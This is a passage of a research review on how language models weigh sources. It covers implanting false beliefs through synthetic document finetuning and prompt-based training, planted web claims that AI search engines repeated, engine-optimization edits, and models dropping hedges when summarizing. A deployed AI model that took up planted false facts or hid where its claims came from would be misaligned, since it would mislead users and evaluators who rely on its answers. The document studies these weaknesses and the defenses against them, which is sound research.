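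In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues (2025) put real web addresses, such as *en.wikipedia.org*, before ordinary web pages and left them out in the last phase of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the test scores of normal training with a third less data. An address predicts a page's topic and style as well as its accuracy, and any of these could have made learning more efficient. To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher would have to attribute the same new claim to sites with different records of accuracy and compare how well the model learned it in each case.

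### Documents with credible, invented or no authorities

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closer to that test in *Believe It or Not*. They taught models false facts through synthetic document finetuning, which means training on generated articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat a false fact as true. For each fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 facts ranged from plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a new league, to egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

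To find out whether the model believed a fact, the researchers did more than ask about it. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had it write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether the belief survived challenge. For example, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or had another model argue with it for four turns. A further model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one:

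belief rate = answers fitting the false fact / answers fitting either fact.

The rate leaves out ambiguous answers. If 40 answers fitted the false fact, 10 fitted the true one and 50 fitted neither, the rate would be 80 percent. A training method that mainly made the model vaguer could therefore look as if it had no effect. The researchers also trained probes on general true and false statements, and these probes usually classified the implanted claims as true, except for the most egregious ones.

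In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the documents looked. Whether the documents named well-known real people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The largest drop came on a test that shows the model two long descriptions in technical language, one true and one false, so unfamiliar vocabulary may have caused part of it.

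Other changes to the documents mattered more. The researchers started with a poor set of documents, some of which contradicted the intended story, mentioned the fact only vaguely or still had blanks such as *[Name Here]*. Belief rose substantially when they removed the contradictions or stated the fact more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

These results don't establish that models ignore credibility in training. Thousands of documents repeated each fact without disagreement, so naming a respected source may have had little further effect. On the simplest questions, belief was already close to its maximum. The researchers also did not include any disreputable sources, or any case in which credible documents contradicted doubtful ones. A test with fewer documents, divided between two sides of a question, would be more sensitive to any effect of credibility.

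### Warnings that a document is false

Explicit warnings were the clearest failure. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. These warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. The model easily recognized the warnings when the researchers asked it whether the documents were trustworthy.

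If a document includes a statement that it was written to deceive, a careful reader has almost no reason to believe its main claim, so these updates were far larger than Bayes' rule would justify. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when they replaced their random tags with *is* and *is not*. Training on *is* produced more correct answers than training on *is not* when they asked for the name behind an alias, but not when they asked about the person's life.

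An instruction to pretend was better than a warning at preventing belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by describing the false facts as false and telling the model to act as if they were true. When questioned without that instruction, the trained model showed no sign of the false belief. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction before documents lowered belief but did not prevent it for every fact. This may be because chat models have had much more practice following an instruction for one conversation only than reading an article under such an instruction.

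### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of false facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that accepts any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. Researchers could use such a model to see how it behaves when it holds a particular false belief, such as that nobody is testing it.

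Each training example has a false fact between the markers, followed by a document that treats the fact as true. The model learns to predict only the document. Sutradhar and Roger added examples with true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the model had to answer as it did before training. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they tested it on facts it had not seen in training.

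An answer counted as showing belief only if it followed the false fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, 9 percent of the original model's answers met this standard, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

Some of this increase comes from the requirement not to mention the source. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the original model followed the false fact in 30 percent of answers, but only 8 percent of all answers did so without mentioning the prompt. After training on 500 documents per fact, these figures rose to 57 and 32 percent. Among answers that followed the false fact, the share that credited the prompt therefore fell from about 73 to 44 percent. This suits the researchers' purpose but is worse for a user who wants to know where a claim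 came from, because the prompt was the only support for these claims and answers that mentioned it were more accurate about their source.

The larger Qwen3.6-27B mostly kept the attribution. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 of the false facts, it followed them in about 90 percent of answers, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in no more than 20 percent of answers.

### How well the beliefs withstand challenge

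Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether their models would defend false claims. They asked a model whether a claim was accurate, then told it that reliable sources contradicted the claim, and finally that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model passed only if it asserted the claim in its first answer and again after each objection. In one conversation, it insisted after both objections that Netflix began in 1998, when the correct year is 1997.

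The trained model maintained the facts more often than the original model did with the same prompt, but less often than models trained separately on each fact. It did worst on egregious facts and on events dated after its original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues had also found that models gave up beliefs from a prompt more easily under pressure than beliefs from training. A model therefore seems less likely to give up a claim learned in training than one in its prompt, even after it has been trained to trust the prompt.

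The objections were vague attributions. The user named no reference and gave no evidence, so a model that conceded could have been reverting to earlier learning or just responding to the phrase *authoritative references*. An objection that cited authorities against a true fact would help to distinguish these explanations.

Further training rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. Its resistance to these objections rose, but still fell short of separate training. Because the reward also covered the written reasoning, the model may have learned to stop mentioning the source without believing the fact any more firmly. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used a method that translates activations in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as *false* and *wrong*. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained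 model, they were about as rare as they were for true facts. The method thus found no sign that the trained model privately rejected the facts, though it could miss doubt that takes another form.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept a claim only when it was labeled. At the two higher learning rates they tried, which change the weights more at each step, the model began to assert false facts even when the prompt contained no labels.

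### When a source label guides learning

The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that a label affects learning when it has helped the model predict other text. In the experiments with tags and invented news sources, the label predicted which claims would match later answers. In Sutradhar and Roger's training, the fact between the markers predicted the content of the document. But in Slocum and colleagues' documents, neither a famous institution nor a warning helped the model predict anything about the false fact elsewhere. Documents preceded by a warning repeated the fact as consistently as those without one, so ignoring the warning did not make the model's predictions worse.

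The model's size is unlikely to be the reason, because the effect of the tags grew with size and the model that gave famous institutions no extra weight had 70 billion parameters. Any preference for them that it learned from its original training on the web may have been too weak to show against thousands of documents that all agree. Web pages name their sources irregularly, often in the middle of the text, and other pages rarely show who was right. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models have only moderate knowledge of which news sites are reliable and barely use it when processing a claim.

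Researchers could test this by combining the two designs. They would train a large model on documents in which one institute's claims repeatedly prove right and another's repeatedly prove wrong, then teach it new false claims attributed to each. If the model absorbed the reliable institute's claims more strongly, the missing element in the earlier documents was a track record. If it absorbed both equally, the number of repetitions probably matters more than the source.

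## Deployed systems: planted attributions and lost qualifiers

Experimenters control whether a model reads *experts say* in a laboratory, but anyone can put the phrase on a web page. It can affect an answer only if a model reads that page. AI search engines, such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode, use retrieval-augmented generation on the web and usually link to their sources in the answer.

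Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, divides the chance that an engine cites a page into three factors:

P(cites the page) = P(searches) × P(finds the page | searches) × P(cites the page | finds it).

New wording can make a model more likely to cite a page it has found, but make the engine less likely to find that page. If the first probability rises by 20 percent and the second falls by 25 percent, the page loses a tenth of its citations (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90).

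### Adding quotations, statistics and citations

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, named the practice of editing pages for such systems "generative engine optimization". They took the top five Google results for a question, had a language model rewrite one of the pages, and gave all five to GPT-3.5. Some rewrites added quotations, citations or statistics, and others only improved the style. They then measured how much of GPT-3.5's answer came from the rewritten page, giving more weight to words near the start of the answer.

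According to Martinez, an unedited page averaged 19.3 percent of the answer. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent. This result is the main source of the popular claim that such edits raise visibility by "up to 40%". The gain doesn't mean 40 percent more readers or a better chance of being found, because the page was already one of the five pages. Polishing the prose raised the share to 24.7 percent, about as much as adding citations (24.6). The study also didn't strictly check whether the added statistics and references were true, so invented evidence could have raised a page's share as readily as real evidence.

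These gains have mostly not appeared in later tests. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how many places earlier a model cited a page after an edit. The table gives the average for GPT-4o mini on three kinds of question, where a negative number means the model cited the page later.

| Change to the page | Web questions | News | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations added | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
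| Quotations added | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Statistics added | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Moved to the best position in the prompt | +0.87 | +0.70 | +1.54 |

Only 3 of the 54 combinations of edit and subject area brought a significant improvement, all in product recommendation. Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the original study to that study's measure, since a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original study also found gains when it gave early sentences more weight.

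In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) used a measure closer to the original one on ten families of newer models. They compared each edited page with the same page plus neutral text of equal length. The next table shows the change in the page's share of the answer, in percentage points.

| | Original study | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +7.9 | −0.3 |
| Statistics | +5.9 | −0.3 |
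| Citations | +5.3 | −0.8 |

Only the small loss from citations was clearly different from zero. The newer models may be less affected by such edits, but the two tests also differed in method. Bajemon and Rochet edited pages by fixed rules instead of having a model rewrite them, and they controlled for length. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from longer or better-written text.

Other rewriting methods have done better. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that rules learned from engines' preferences substantially raised the visibility of even the least visible pages in a test engine. But such tests usually fix the set of pages in advance. Martinez describes a larger simulation, SAGEO Arena, that included the search step. There, rewriting the body of a page reduced how often it appeared in the top 20 results by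 about 9 percent and how often the model cited it by 6 percent.

### Confident pages and hedged pages

Hedges can make a model less likely to cite a page. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models pairs of product reviews that used invented brand names and differed in one respect, and recorded which review each model cited first. In one pair, a robot vacuum "delivers exceptional cleaning" in one review and "might possibly deliver cleaning" in the other. The table gives the odds that the models cited the first-named version first. Odds of 4.75 to 1, for example, mean that they cited it first 83 percent of the time.

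| | Confident over hedged | Evidence over no evidence | Listed first over listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.75 | 2.09 | over 10,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.44 | 5.91 | 1,795 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 10.6 | 46.3 | over 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 754 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 599 | 8.00 | over 10,000 |

The largest figures are imprecise and show only that one version nearly always won. Not every figure in the table is statistically reliable. The hedged reviews were also full of qualifiers, so the experiment can't show the effect of a single *may*. Still, if engines are more likely to cite confident pages, a careful writer will lose citations to a careless one who makes the same claim without hedging. The hedge would then be missing from the answer even if the model summarized its sources perfectly.

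The position effect looks much smaller in realistic conditions. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) recorded GPT-5.4's own searches on everyday questions and found 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. The model cited 85.1 percent of the pages it first saw at rank 1, compared with 42.8 percent at rank 5. But when the researchers swapped the two pages in a pair and had the model write the answer again, the higher position added only 7.9 percentage points, and nothing in a second test. Search engines tend to put better pages first, which probably explains much of the original gap. The measures also differ, because a typical answer cited six pages, and a page could be cited without coming first.

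Selvam and Ghosh also had the model answer identical prompts twice, and whether it cited a page changed 15 percent of the time. If a publisher tries an edit once and sees a new citation, the citation may therefore be due to chance.

### Why a page reaches the answer

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) covers 468,037 citations collected over 90 days from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, using commercial questions about home internet and business software. In the home-internet data, pages that named an author had 14.9 percent more citations than other pages. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only pages from the same website. Named authors are evidently more common on sites that engines cite often for other reasons. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore (2026) found the same pattern for question-and-answer blocks and structured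 data in about two million citations.

Among pages of the same site, being found by ChatGPT's own search explained 32 percent of the variation in citations, while the features of the page explained 2.8 percent. Pages did better when their titles and paragraphs matched the questions people asked. These findings are associations, and the engines ran small, cheap models, but like the experiments, the findings suggest that credentials on the page play a minor role.

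ChatGPT also relied on what it had learned in training. In 46 percent of the cases where it named a brand, no page supported the mention. A reader who sees links under such an answer could easily assume that every statement came from one of them.

### Invented authorities in chatbot answers

If search matters more than credentials, chatbots should be most likely to repeat an invented claim when few other pages address the question. In one of two well-known tests that fit this description, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote on his personal website in 2026 that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* reports that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within a day. Germain's own article, reprinted in Namibian Sun as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's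 AI and it only took 20 minutes*, reports that Claude did not treat the claim as true and that the other chatbots sometimes noted that it might be a joke.

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about *bixonimania*, an invented eye condition supposedly linked to screens. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions that mentioned only discolored eyelids. The second kind is more worrying, because real conditions could explain the symptom and the model had other medical text to draw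 on.

The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was entirely made up. Models therefore repeated the claim despite an explicit warning in its source, as they did in the training experiments of Slocum and colleagues. It's unclear whether the chatbots had learned about the disease in training or found it by searching. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also took the preprints as genuine and cited them in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper.

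Neither test gives a rate, because nobody counted how often the chatbots rejected the claims. There are estimates for Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported that about 33 percent of answers repeated them. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5 percent of answers and references to the network in 8 percent. NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests from users who wanted to spread the claims, so its figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the references mostly to a shortage of better sources on narrow topics, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

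Schuster and colleagues found that a repeated table outweighed a more credible source, so repeating a claim across many sites could exploit the same weakness. But the low rate in the second study suggests that claims repeated on the web often don't reach the answer.

### Audits of the sources that engines cite

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to ordinary Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first page of ordinary results listed 10.3. Of all the websites that appeared, 37 percent came only from the AI engines, which also favored less popular sites. The AI engines' sources were on average no more credible than those of ordinary search, although the credibility ratings covered only news sites.

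An engine's link is an attribution, since it implies that the linked page supports the sentence beside it. Martinez reports that in a 2023 audit of four engines, cited pages fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. A 2026 study of Google's AI Overviews found too little support for about 11 percent of 98,020 claims. The two studies use different units, so comparing their figures doesn't measure progress, but both show that even a link to an excellent source can accompany a claim the source never made.

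### From "may" to "does"

A model may drop a claim's qualifiers when it passes the claim on. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that broadened the original conclusions, for example by replacing a past-tense result (*the drug reduced pain in these patients*) with a general claim (*the drug reduces pain*), or by turning a finding into a recommendation.

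Most models broadened conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization as summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all the models tested predate the leading models of late 2026.

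For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or wrong attribution, in 31 percent. An earlier BBC audit found that 13 percent of the quotations that chatbots attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not appear in the article.

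None of these figures measures how often models drop *may* or *reportedly*. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how widely a conclusion applied, and the broadcasters counted several kinds of sourcing error together. Belem and colleagues' headline test, in which ChatGPT dropped a hedge, comes closer but covered only two examples.

An invented example shows why the loss matters. Suppose a web page contains this sentence:

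- According to its manufacturer, the drug may have reduced migraines in a small trial.

A model summarizes the page, and someone publishes the summary:

- The drug reduces migraines.

The summary omits the hedge, the size of the trial and the manufacturer's interest in the result. A second model then finds the summary while answering a patient's question. Suppose this model has no other evidence and starts by assigning the claim a probability of 0.50. Suppose also that hedged claims like the original are true 60 percent of the time, and flat claims from careful writers are true 90 percent of the time. The model should assign the original claim a probability of 0.60, but it will assign 0.90 if it treats the summary as a careful writer's flat claim.

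The second model could allow for careless summaries. If 40 percent of the flat sentences in such summaries had a hedge in the original, they would be true 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 78 percent of the time. That estimate is right on average but still too high for this drug, and the model can't recover the missing hedge from the summary. Finding the original page as well could make the estimate worse. If the model treats the two pages as independent, it multiplies odds of 1.5 by odds of 9 and reaches a probability of 0.93, although the summary adds no evidence to the original.

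The missing hedge could also change what the second model does, as hedges did in Kwon's experiment with access requests.

Keeping a hedge only partly solves the problem if a model wrote it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models use each hedge for a stable level of confidence. A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by having it answer the question several more times and counting how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. The model's average confidence when using a hedge on one set of questions predicted its confidence when using that hedge on similar questions with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different kind of task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

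Most models ranked their wordings fairly consistently from task to task, but much of this consistency came from sentences without a hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left those sentences out. So a model that reads *probably* in another model's output can infer some doubt, but it can't reliably infer how much.

### Developers' rules and other defenses

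AI companies have written rules for text that comes from neither the developer nor the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives no authority by default to quoted text, attached files or tool outputs. The model should treat any instructions in them as information rather than obey them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool results. Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, because people sometimes claim false authority to get around a model's safeguards.

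A rule about instructions covers a web page that orders a model to recommend a drug, but it doesn't determine how much weight the model should give a page's claim that *experts recommend this drug*. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking Claude to judge how reliable its inputs are. For instance, Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. This guidance describes an aim, however, and the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested, including an older Claude, barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable news sites.

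Developers can also choose the sources themselves. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-level scale of PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization. They scored the models from 0 to 1, giving each level equal weight. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Web search raised scores moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles are on the web. When the researchers supplied summaries from a database of those articles, scores rose by an average of 233 percent, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

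However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article about the claim being checked, so the models often only had to find the right summary and copy its rating. The result is good evidence that they will use a reliable source when a developer provides one, but it provides little information about whether they could judge the evidence themselves, or what they would do if someone planted a false verdict in the database.

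Automatic filters offer some protection on the open web. Bajemon and Rochet built a score for web pages that limits the reward for piling on quotations, statistics and similar features. In their tests, exaggerating one of these features gained a page at most 6 points out of 100, but the score detected none of the attacks of other kinds. Martinez describes a method that compares the retrieved documents with each other, which reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80 percent. A strict filter may exclude a small company that honestly describes its own product, while a lenient one favors whoever can publish the most pages.
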